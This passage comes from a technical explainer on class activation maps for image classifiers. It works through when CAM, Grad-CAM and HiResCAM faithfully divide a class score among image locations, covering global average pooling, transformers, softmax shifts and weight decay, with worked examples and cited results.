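If we hold *μ* and *σ* fixed at their values for one image, the score is linear in the channel averages. It then divides among locations as before, apart from a constant, with *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* *γ<sub>k</sub>*/*σ* as the weight of channel *k*. But *μ* and *σ* depend on the activations that the map is supposed to explain.

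The mean is an average of averages, so we could divide it among the locations too. The standard deviation *σ* is a bigger problem because its squares and square root combine the activations of different locations. Setting one location to zero changes *σ*, which rescales the contributions of all the others.

If every activation in the last feature maps doubles in a network with the CAM architecture, the map doubles and so does the score, apart from the bias. In ConvNeXt, *μ* and *σ* double as well, so the scores stay almost the same. (They can change very slightly because the software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) But a map drawn with the CAM formula would still double, suggesting twice as much evidence.

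The formula also goes wrong within a single image if it uses the output layer's weights without *γ<sub>k</sub>*. Channels with a large *γ<sub>k</sub>* then count for too little, which can change which location ranks highest. Including *γ<sub>k</sub>* and *σ* gives a reasonable map for one image, though the map treats the normalisation as fixed.

Karjauv lists ConvNeXt as a network with global average pooling, which is correct. But in PyTorch's version, scores computed separately at each location would not average exactly to the class score.

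Normalisation before the pooling doesn't invalidate the map, because the derivation can start from whatever grid of activations enters the pooling. In PyTorch's DenseNet (*Source code for torchvision.models.densenet*), for example, the last feature maps go through normalisation, a ReLU, global average pooling and one linear layer. The map is exact if we compute it from the activations after the ReLU. If we use the activations before the ReLU, the map includes negative values that the network sets to zero.

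### Class tokens in transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Many versions add one more token, the class token, which does not belong to any patch. The tokens exchange information through several layers of attention. At the end, PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vision_transformer* passes only the class token to the output layer. If its values are *t<sub>k</sub>*, the score is

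*S<sub>c</sub>* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* *t<sub>k</sub>* + *b<sub>c</sub>*

This formula has no terms for individual locations, so we cannot use it to divide the score among them. The final patch tokens do not appear in it, so replacing them with random numbers would not change the score. The class token gets its information about the image through attention to the patch tokens from earlier layers.

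One can still apply the output weights to the final patch tokens as if they were a feature map, and the result can look convincing. When Karjauv did this with a ViT-B/16, the correct class came first at 72.7% of the locations on the object, compared with 33.7% for ResNet-50, which has the CAM architecture. The transformer's map showed quantities that played no part in the score, yet it was much better at pointing to the object than ResNet-50's map, which was an exact account of the score.

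Karjauv presents the transformer result only as a sign that the patch tokens retain information about the class, not as an exact division. Such a sign may be enough for finding objects, but not for explaining a prediction.

If a transformer averages its final patch tokens and passes the averages to a single linear layer, the class activation map is exact for those tokens. But attention has already mixed information between patches, so a token's position may not match the position of the evidence in the image.

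### Which common networks meet the condition

The table gives the usual ending of eight well-known kinds of network. "Pooling" means global average pooling.

| Network | Ending | Condition met? | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Pooling, one linear layer | Yes | Karjauv |
| DenseNet | Normalisation, ReLU, pooling, one linear layer | Yes, for activations after the ReLU | PyTorch |
| GoogLeNet | Pooling, one linear layer | Yes | *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* |
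| EfficientNet | Pooling, one linear layer | Yes | Karjauv |
| VGG | Several fully connected layers | No | Zhou and colleagues |
| MobileNetV3 | Pooling, linear layer, Hardswish, linear layer | No | PyTorch |
| ConvNeXt | Pooling, layer normalisation, one linear layer | Only with the image's mean and spread held fixed | PyTorch |
| ViT with a class token | Class token, one linear layer | No | PyTorch |

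A network's name isn't enough to establish that its class activation maps are valid, because different versions can have different endings. Karjauv notes that the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, uses attention to combine the locations, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 averages them. People who adapt a trained network to new classes may also replace its output layer with several layers. It is safest to read the model's code and check the map's mean against the class score on a few inputs.

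### The cost of rebuilding a network

Two of the three networks that Zhou and colleagues rebuilt for class activation maps originally ended in fully connected layers. The table shows how often each network's top prediction on ImageNet was wrong before and after the rebuilding.

| Network | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| VGGnet | 31.2% | 33.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% |
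| AlexNet with two added convolutional layers | – | 44.9% |

These figures include the effects of changes other than pooling. GoogLeNet already ended in global average pooling, and Zhou and colleagues removed some of its later convolutional layers only to get a finer grid. Its loss of 3.1 percentage points therefore came from making the maps sharper, not from meeting the pooling condition. They also made several changes at once to VGGnet and AlexNet, including adding a convolutional layer before the pooling.

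Removing the fully connected layers lowered AlexNet's classification accuracy by 8.5 points, by far the largest drop among the networks. Adding two convolutional layers recovered most of that loss. The rebuilt network also needed those layers to locate objects better than an older method, which measures how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. That method had a top-1 localisation error of 65.17% with the original AlexNet. Class activation maps from the rebuilt network had an error of 67.19% without the added layers and 63.75% with them.

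Rebuilding also changes the model being explained, which accuracy figures do not measure. The rebuilt network has different layers and, after further training, different weights, so its maps are faithful only to that network. If a hospital wants to know why its existing VGG classifier flagged a particular scan, a map from a rebuilt version would show only which parts of the scan the rebuilt version relied on.

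Many people can now avoid these drawbacks because ResNet, DenseNet and EfficientNet already end in global average pooling and a linear output. The ResNet-50 that Karjauv used classifies 80.3% of ImageNet images correctly and the EfficientNet 78.4%, compared with 66.6% for the best of the rebuilt networks in 2015. A user can therefore get exact maps from a far more accurate network without changing it. Better designs and training may explain the improvement, so it does not show that pooling helps accuracy.

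Karjauv's paired networks give a more direct estimate of how a linear output layer affects accuracy. With one linear layer instead of three layers with ReLUs, ResNet-18 was 0.9 points less accurate, while the small transformer was 0.2 points more accurate. Two comparisons cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that a network trained with a linear output layer from the start now loses about a point of accuracy or less.

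Some researchers choose global average pooling so that they can compute class activation maps. *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles* gives this as its main reason for using the pooling in both its convolutional network and its transformer. The choice is harder for someone who wants to use an existing model that ends differently. The most accurate vision transformer in PyTorch's collection, for example, classifies 88.6% of ImageNet images correctly, but it passes only its class token to the output layer.

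## What gradient-based versions keep and lose without pooling

The CAM formula needs a single weight connecting each channel to each class, which many networks don't have. They do have gradients, which measure how the class score responds to each activation in the last feature maps. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map and uses the result as the channel's weight. HiResCAM uses the gradient at each location without averaging. The two methods give the same map if global average pooling directly follows the feature maps. Without pooling, Grad-CAM can highlight places that had no effect on the score.

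### The two formulas

The gradient of the class score with respect to one activation is written ∂*S<sub>c</sub>*/∂*f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*). Software computes the gradients for all activations in one backward pass, the same procedure used in training to work out how to adjust a network's weights.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the mean gradient of each channel,

*g<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*x*,*y*</sub> ∂*S<sub>c</sub>*/∂*f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*)

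and use it where CAM uses the output weight:

*G<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *g<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*)

They then set negative cells to zero. The examples below leave out that last step so that the maps are easier to compare.

Grad-CAM works for any output that has a gradient, without rebuilding or retraining the network. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to an unmodified VGG-16 and to networks that write captions or answer questions about images. Grad-CAM became far more popular than most of its successors. A table in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) lists 31,032 citations for it and 3,748 for a refinement called Grad-CAM++.

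Rachel Draelos and Lawrence Carin introduced HiResCAM in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

*H<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> [∂*S<sub>c</sub>*/∂*f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*)] *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*)

Grad-CAM scales each channel's feature map by one number and adds up the results, so a negative number reverses the sign of that channel's entire map. HiResCAM can strengthen one part of a feature map, weaken another and reverse the sign of a third.

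### Why pooling makes the maps agree

In the CAM architecture, as in the chest X-ray network described earlier, the gradient is

∂*S<sub>c</sub>*/∂*f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>*/*N*

It is the same at every location, or spatially flat, so averaging it changes nothing:

*G<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = *H<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>* *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = *M<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*)/*N*

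All three maps coincide, apart from the factor 1/*N*. The gradient methods therefore show each location's contribution to the score directly.

The flat gradient comes from the pooling alone, whatever layers follow it. Suppose the score is any differentiable function *q* of the channel means, *S<sub>c</sub>* = *q*(*F*<sub>1</sub>, …, *F<sub>K</sub>*), where *K* is the number of channels. By the chain rule,

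∂*S<sub>c</sub>*/∂*f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*N*) ∂*q*/∂*F<sub>k</sub>*

The gradient is again the same at every location, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM also agree for MobileNetV3, which has two linear layers after the pooling, and for ConvNeXt, which has a normalisation there. However, neither method can divide these models' class scores exactly among the locations.

For example, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, turned malicious programs into images and trained networks to sort them into 17 families. Each network was a MobileNetV2 with global average pooling, a 256-unit ReLU layer and an output layer. The Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps they compared, scaled to run from 0 to 1, differed by 0.00000004 on average and by at most 0.0000003.

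Bhavikatti and Stamp attribute the agreement to the small size of the last feature maps, which are 7 by 7. The pooling explains it better, since the chain rule then makes the two maps agree on a grid of any size, apart from rounding errors. They found no real difference, so they used only Grad-CAM for the rest of their measurements. That was reasonable, but the agreement does not show that either map is exact, because their networks have a ReLU layer after the pooling.

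### What averaging does to a flattened layer

The maps can differ even on a small grid if the network flattens its feature maps instead of pooling them. Suppose the small network has a separate weight for every channel at every location, and no bias. For "dog", the weight of channel 1 is 0 at the top left and 1 at the other three locations, and the weight of channel 2 is 0.5 everywhere.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
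|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Weight of channel 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Activation of channel 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | |
| Weight of channel 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| True contribution | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The score of 2 comes entirely from the two locations on the right, so setting the top left to zero would not change it. Yet the Grad-CAM map peaks at the top left, with three times the value of any other location.

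The gradient in this network equals the weights, and the mean weight of channel 1 is 0.75. That mean comes entirely from three locations where the channel is inactive. Grad-CAM applies this mean to the one location where the channel is active, although the network's weight there is zero. Rescaling the map cannot correct this, because the peak is in the wrong place.

Global max pooling causes a similar error in Grad-CAM. In the earlier max-pooling example, channel 1 was 4 at the top left and 3 at the top right, and only the 4 counted towards the score. The gradient for channel 1 is therefore 1 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. HiResCAM gives 4, 1, 0 and 0 (if the tie in channel 2 goes to the top right), which is the map that Alameda-Pineda and colleagues designed for max pooling. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel and gives 1, 1, 0 and 0.25, which is a quarter of the map that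 the CAM formula wrongly gives for that network.

### Why HiResCAM is exact for one linear layer but not for two

If a network flattens its feature maps into one linear layer, the gradient with respect to *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*) is the weight that multiplies it, *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>*(*x*, *y*). Putting this into the HiResCAM formula gives

*H<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>*(*x*, *y*) *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*)

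This is the exact map for flattened networks described earlier. Its values add up to the score minus the bias, and setting a location to zero lowers the score by exactly that location's value on the map. As with CAM, the proof holds for any weights.

Using gradients as weights to compute each location's contribution requires those weights to stay fixed while the activations change. If there is a second layer after a ReLU, the gradient depends on which outputs of the first layer are above zero, and removing a location can change this. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change in an activation, but a contribution is the effect of the whole activation.

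In the earlier network, the score for "dog" is ReLU(*F*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>2</sub> − 1.5), which is 0.5 when both means equal 1. The gradient is 0.25 for both channels at every location, so HiResCAM gives 1 at the top left and 0.5 at each location on the right. These values add up to 2, four times the score, because the map leaves out the −1.5 inside the ReLU. Setting the top left to zero lowers the score by 0.5, half the value the map gives that location.

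Removing all the biases would make the values add up to the score, but individual values could still be wrong. If the score were ReLU(2*F*<sub>1</sub> − *F*<sub>2</sub>), HiResCAM would give 2 at the top left and −0.5 at each location on the right, which add up to the score of 1. But setting the top left to zero would lower the score by 1 rather than 2, because the ReLU stops it at zero.

Draelos and Carin therefore limit their guarantee to networks with one fully connected layer. They knew of no gradient-based method with a similar guarantee for every convolutional network. HiResCAM does have a weaker guarantee in any network. If the score does not depend on a location at all, the gradient there is zero, so the map is zero there too. Grad-CAM can give such a location a nonzero value, as the flattened example shows.

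The same property makes HiResCAM blank when it is computed from the final patch tokens of a vision transformer with a class token. The score does not use the final patch tokens, so their gradients are zero, and Grad-CAM is blank too. A non-blank map requires tokens from an earlier layer, and attention and other non-linear steps lie between those tokens and the score.

### How much the averaging matters in trained networks

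The flattened example has weights chosen to make Grad-CAM fail. Draelos and Carin tested whether the maps also differ in trained networks, using PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlines around objects of 20 classes. They gave variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 a single fully connected layer without global average pooling, because the two methods would have agreed with pooling. They trained the networks on 7,087 images, using only whole-image labels, and compared the maps on 1,449 other images.

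HiResCAM is exact for networks of this kind, so its maps served as the ground truth for which locations each network used. The Grad-CAM maps were compared with them using a distance based on the squared differences between cells. The mean distance was above zero for all 20 classes on both networks. The smallest mean, 0.63 for sofas, and the largest, 3.03 for aeroplanes, were both on the ResNet variant.

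The test shows that trained weights vary enough between locations for averaging to change the maps. It adds nothing to the proof that HiResCAM is exact, because HiResCAM's distance is zero by construction. We also can't tell from the distances alone whether a person would draw a different conclusion from the two maps.

Draelos and Carin showed 42 online workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the ResNet variant, without saying which was which. The workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, and smoother or rounder for all 20. In examples from chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps could wrongly conclude that the model relied on areas outside the lungs, and reject it.

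Yet Grad-CAM was better at covering the objects. The usual measure is the area shared by the highlight and the outline, divided by the area that either of them covers. Draelos and Carin chose the best cut-off for each method, class and network, and got these averages:

| Network | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8% | 29.1% |
| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4% | 28.9% |

The advantage varied. On the DenseNet variant, HiResCAM had higher overlap for 9 of the 20 classes, including birds (31.4% against 25.4%).

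Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM highlights areas beyond those the network used. Classifiers often rely on a small distinctive part of an object, so a highlight that spreads too far may happen to cover more of the object. This helps someone who wants to outline the object, but it does not make the map a more faithful record of what the network used, since a network can use evidence outside the object.

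### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which part of the correct map is known in advance. They started from VGG-16, which flattens its last feature maps and passes them through three fully connected layers. They removed the last max pooling layer, which left a 14 by 14 grid, and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the grid's bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer. The class scores can therefore depend only on the top five rows.

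Locations in those five rows still depend on pixels some way below them, because each convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced these connections back through the network. They found that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, cannot affect any score, so a faithful map should show nothing there.

After training on ImageNet, the masked network ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask. It ranked the correct class first for 66.5% of images, compared with 71.5% without the mask. The small loss is plausible because the main object in an ImageNet photograph is usually near the centre. The masked network is therefore still a competent classifier, although the mask is artificial.

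#### The result for random weights

Before training this network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a theorem about a simpler one. It has a convolutional layer with *V* filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer, and its linear weights for the bottom half of the grid are zero. All the other weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance *τ*<sup>2</sup>. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any location is at least

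((*V* − 20)/√*V*) × √(*h*′*w*′/(16π)) × (*τ*<sup>2</sup>/(*hw*)) × ‖**m**‖

Here *h* × *w* is the size of the feature maps before the max pooling and *h*′ × *w*′ is their size after it. The last factor, ‖**m**‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch of the image under that location. It is zero only if the patch is completely black. Grad-CAM is therefore expected to highlight every part of the image that is not completely black, including the half that the network does not use.

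This result depends on Grad-CAM's final step, which sets negative values to zero. With random weights, the map is as likely to be negative as positive at an ignored location, so its average there is zero before this step and positive after it. The theorem thus shows that Grad-CAM does not guarantee a value of zero at ignored locations, but not that any particular map will highlight them.

#### The results after training

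The theorem applies to networks before training, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the trained VGG on two sets of 100 images. Every image had one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the part the network cannot use. They made the first set by joining the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another, and the second by having an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another.

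The paper's score is the size of the map in the unused zone divided by the size of the whole map, where size is the square root of the sum of squared values. This differs from the zone's share of the total highlight. A uniform map would score about 49 out of 100, although the zone covers only 24% of the image. The table gives the average scores for eight methods.

| Method | What determines the weights | Joined photographs | Generated images |
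|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Gradient at each location | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | Score when the channel masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score without the channel | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Mean gradient of the channel | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | Mean gradient, weighted by activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Mean of positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
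| Opti-CAM | Search for weights that keep the score high | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the activations | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted the unused zone. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not use gradients, so gradients are not the cause. The seven methods that failed all give each channel a single weight for the whole grid. If a channel responds to fur and the network uses that channel only in the top five rows, these methods also highlight fur at the bottom. Eigen-CAM did worst, scoring slightly below a uniform map.

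These figures show that a Grad-CAM map can highlight regions the network did not use, contrary to the common reading of such maps. Plain global average pooling rules out this failure because it gives every location the same weight. The figures do not estimate how wrong Grad-CAM maps are for an ordinary VGG, which has no zone that it completely ignores.

HiResCAM scored zero because the gradient is zero in all nine masked rows. But when Taimeskhanov and colleagues enlarged its maps to the size of the image, the bottom 61% was blank, much more than the 24% of the image that the network cannot use. The other 37% can affect the score through the unmasked rows above, so a user could wrongly conclude that the network ignored that part of the image.

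The blank cells are correct for the last feature maps. The mistake comes from enlarging the grid as if each location depended only on the pixels directly beneath it. People enlarge class activation maps the same way, so HiResCAM is no worse than CAM in this respect. The zero score also tests only one property. HiResCAM's values in the top five rows are not guaranteed to be exact contributions, because this VGG has three fully connected layers.

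### Averaging as a projection

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, give a geometric description of what averaging loses. They arrange the gradients in a matrix **G**, with one row for each location and one column for each channel. Grad-CAM replaces each column with a constant column that has the same mean, which removes any variation between locations. This projects the column onto the uniform vector, (1, 1, …, 1), and gives the closest constant column to the original. In the flattened example, channel 1's column changes from (0, 1, 1, 1) to (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75).

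They also relate this loss to the class score. If the activations change by a small amount Δ**A**, the score changes by approximately the sum of each gradient times its change. A map that uses a different set of weights, **W**, predicts this change with an error of at most

‖**G** − **W**‖ × ‖Δ**A**‖

where the double bars again mean the square root of the sum of squares. HiResCAM uses **W** = **G**, so the error is zero. For Grad-CAM, the first factor measures the variation that averaging removed.

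The main proposition compares Grad-CAM with the best rank-one approximation of **G**. In a rank-one matrix, every column is a multiple of a single spatial pattern. Grad-CAM's weights have this form, but their pattern is always uniform, whereas the best approximation uses the pattern that fits **G** most closely. Grad-CAM's first factor therefore cannot be smaller than the best approximation's. The two are equal if and only if the uniform vector, scaled to length one, is a leading left singular vector of **G**, so that no other single pattern accounts for more of the gradient.

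Grad-CAM can have error even when equality holds in this proposition. The proposition allows equality in more cases than the paper's abstract, which says that it occurs "only when the gradient is spatially flat". Suppose a flattened layer gives channel 1 a weight of 1 everywhere, and gives channel 2 weights of 0.5 on the left and −0.5 on the right. The uniform pattern accounts for four-fifths of the squared gradient, more than any other, so Grad-CAM ties with the best rank-one approximation. But because the mean weight of channel 2 is zero, Grad-CAM gives 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. The true contributions also include −1 at each location on the right, so the map omits all the evidence against "dog".

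The error is zero only if every column of **G** is constant, meaning that each channel's gradient is the same at all locations, though it can differ between channels. Global average pooling guarantees this, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note for the last block of a ResNet. If one linear layer follows the pooling, the map is exact even for large changes, such as removing a location, but with non-linear layers it is guaranteed to be exact only for small changes.

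It also covers only the activations that enter the pooling. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used EfficientNets, which end in pooling and a linear layer, yet their Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps differed. On 859 brain scans, the highest point of the map was inside the tumour 19.9% of the time for Grad-CAM and 25.4% for HiResCAM. The maps differed because the feature maps were taken before the last non-linear function, Swish. The slope of Swish depends on the activation, so the gradient at those feature maps is no longer the same at every position. Taking the activations after Swish would have made the two maps identical.

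Their own method keeps only the strongest spatial patterns in the gradient, at most three in their main tests. At the same layer, its typical map had 2.19 times as much of its highlight in the tumour as a uniform map would, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. Even the five strongest patterns accounted for only 63–69% of the gradient's squared size, so the method discarded much of the gradient. Here too, the map that located the object best was not the one that followed the score most closely.

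### The case for Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM's main advantage over CAM is that it can explain an existing model such as VGG without rebuilding it. Selvaraju and colleagues found that it located objects about as well as CAM. With one guess per image, the localisation error was 56.5% for Grad-CAM on the original VGG-16 and 57.2% for CAM on a rebuilt version. With five guesses, the error was 46.4% for Grad-CAM and 45.1% for CAM. The test requires the right class as well as a good box, so it helps that the original network classified more accurately. Its first guess was wrong for 30.4% of images, compared with 33.4% for the rebuilt version.

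The Grad-CAM paper also argues that Grad-CAM is more faithful than CAM. The reference for this comparison was a map of how much the class score changed when each patch of an image was covered. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with this reference was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both correlations are low. The methods were also tested on different networks, so the result can't show that Grad-CAM's weighting is better. On a single network with the CAM architecture, their maps would differ only in scale and in the removal of negative cells.

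Grad-CAM depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that its maps change when random values replace a network's weights. This property is necessary for a faithful map but not sufficient. In the flattened example, changing the weights would change the Grad-CAM map, but with the original weights the map still peaks at a location the network ignores.

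None of these arguments is a reason to prefer Grad-CAM to HiResCAM, which works on the same networks and also needs only one backward pass. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe the two methods' running times as indistinguishable. They also compared the methods by removing pixels in the order of the map's values and by restoring pixels in that order. If the map is faithful, removal should lower the score quickly and restoration should raise it quickly. HiResCAM had slightly better averages on both tests, for brain scans and for ordinary photographs. On the photographs, HiResCAM averaged 0.341 against Grad-CAM's 0.361 for removal, where lower is better, and 0.854 against 0.837 for restoration, where higher is better. The differences are modest, and removing pixels creates images unlike the training images, but the differences are in the direction the algebra predicts.

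Grad-CAM may still be preferable for outlining objects because its larger, smoother highlights can help. Eshghi and colleagues conclude that no single weighting rule guarantees faithful, high-resolution maps with little computation on every model. For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend CAM for a network with the CAM architecture, or HiResCAM for any network that ends in one fully connected layer.

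Neither gradient method is exact for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG. A direct check is to set one location of the last feature maps to zero, rerun only the layers after those maps and record the fall in the score. A 14 by 14 grid needs 196 such runs, which take little compute because they skip the convolutional layers. The falls need not add up to the score, but each one is the actual change in the model's score when that location is set to zero.

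## What the softmax and the colour scale do to the map

A class activation map divides a class score among locations, but the softmax computes the network's predicted probabilities from the differences between class scores. Two networks can therefore give the same probabilities for every image and still have very different maps. The usual colour scale drops the map's negative values and rescales the rest.

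### The same probabilities with a different map

If every class score rises by the same amount *t*, the softmax multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by *e<sup>t</sup>*, so no probability changes. One way to raise all the scores equally is to add a number *v<sub>k</sub>* to the weight of channel *k* for every class. Each class score then becomes

*S<sub>c</sub>* + Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *v<sub>k</sub>* *F<sub>k</sub>*

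and each map becomes

*M<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*) + Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *v<sub>k</sub>* *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*)

Neither addition depends on the class. But the addition to the map varies between locations, so it can move the map's peak.

In the network for dogs and cats, adding **v** = (−1, 1) to each class's weights changes those for "dog" from (1, 0.5) to (0, 1.5) and those for "cat" from (−0.5, 1) to (−1.5, 2).

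| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog", original weights | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| "Dog", shifted weights | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| "Cat", original weights | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| "Cat", shifted weights | −6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| "Dog" minus "cat", either weights | 6 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Both networks give "dog" a probability of 73%. On this photograph the changes to the two channels happen to cancel, so the scores are also the same. On other photographs the scores may change, but always by the same amount for both classes.

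The original map for "dog" peaks at the top left, where the new map is zero. Each map accounts exactly for its own network's score. In the shifted network, setting the top left to zero leaves the score for "dog" at 1.5, as the map shows, but raises the score for "cat" from 0.5 to 2. The probability of "dog" falls to 38%, as in the original network. Someone who looked only at the new map for "dog" would think the top left was irrelevant, although the network would have predicted "cat" without it.

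Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, make the same argument about CAM. They add that subtracting a large enough number from every weight makes all the positive weights negative without changing any probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, generalise the argument by adding an arbitrary function of the input to all the class scores. They conclude that individual scores and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". This is right for explaining the probabilities, but too strong for describing how a particular network computes a score.

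### What the probabilities determine

The softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities depend only on the difference between their scores. For classes *c* and *d*,

log(*p<sub>c</sub>*/*p<sub>d</sub>*) = *S<sub>c</sub>* − *S<sub>d</sub>* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*x*,*y*</sub> [*M<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*) − *M<sub>d</sub>*(*x*, *y*)] + *b<sub>c</sub>* − *b<sub>d</sub>*

Apart from the biases, the difference between two classes' maps therefore splits the log of this ratio among the locations. In the example, the top left adds 1.5 to the lead of "dog" over "cat", and each location on the right subtracts 0.25. The total lead is 1, so "dog" is *e* (about 2.7) times as probable as "cat".

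Shifting the weights cannot change this difference map. More generally, any two output layers that compute the same probabilities from the same feature maps have the same difference maps, as long as the channel averages can vary independently, but their individual maps can differ. Statisticians often remove this ambiguity by choosing a reference class, as Fuetterer, Nalenz and colleagues (2025) describe in *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach*, and subtracting its weights from those of every class. If "cat" is the reference, all its weights become zero and its map is blank for every photograph, while the map for "dog" becomes the difference map.

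*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes Grad-CAM as an answer to "Why P?", where P is the predicted class. A difference map instead shows why the network scored P higher than a particular alternative. With 1,000 classes there are 999 alternatives, so the user has to choose one, such as the runner-up, or combine them.

One way to combine them is to apply Grad-CAM to the probability instead of the score. Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive the gradient of the probability in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*. In the CAM architecture, it gives the map

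(*p<sub>c</sub>*/*N*) [*M<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*) − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* *M<sub>i</sub>*(*x*, *y*)]

Computing the map from the class probability instead of the score subtracts from *M<sub>c</sub>* the average of all the class maps, weighted by their probabilities. Because the probabilities sum to one, any shift shared by all the maps cancels out. But the map fades to zero as *p<sub>c</sub>* approaches 1, because the weighted average approaches *M<sub>c</sub>*. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with scores, although they generally favour probabilities for methods that add up gradients over a series of inputs.

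*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) points out that a method that bases its maps on the gradient of the probability has an obvious advantage when the test measures changes in the probability.

### How training limits the shift

The shifted weights in the example are artificial, and ordinary training makes large shifts unlikely. Most training uses weight decay, which keeps weights small by shrinking each one slightly at every step. Among output layers with the same probabilities, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when each channel's weights sum to zero over the classes. In the example this sum of squares is 2.5 for the original weights and 8.5 for the shifted ones. Its minimum is 1.25, with weights of 0.75 and −0.25 for "dog" and −0.75 and 0.25 for "cat". The map for "dog" is then 3, −0.5, 0 and −0.5, which is half the difference map.

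In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) worked out how quickly weight decay removes a shift. Without weight decay, and with very small training steps, the sum of a channel's output weights over the classes stays at its initial value. With weight decay of strength *λ*, that initial value is multiplied by *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>, where *t* is the number of steps times the learning rate (the size of each step). The sums measured in a VGG-16 trained on small photographs closely followed this formula.

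The decay can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and *λ* = 0.0001, 67% of the initial sum would remain after 40,000 steps. Momentum, a common technique that carries part of each step over into the next, makes the decay about ten times as fast at a typical setting of 0.9, so about 2% would remain.

The shift also depends on the initial sum. If the initial weights are independent random numbers around zero, their average over 1,000 classes is typically only about 1/32 the size of a single weight, so the shift starts small even without weight decay. With two classes, the average is about 70% of the size of a single weight, so weight decay has more to remove.

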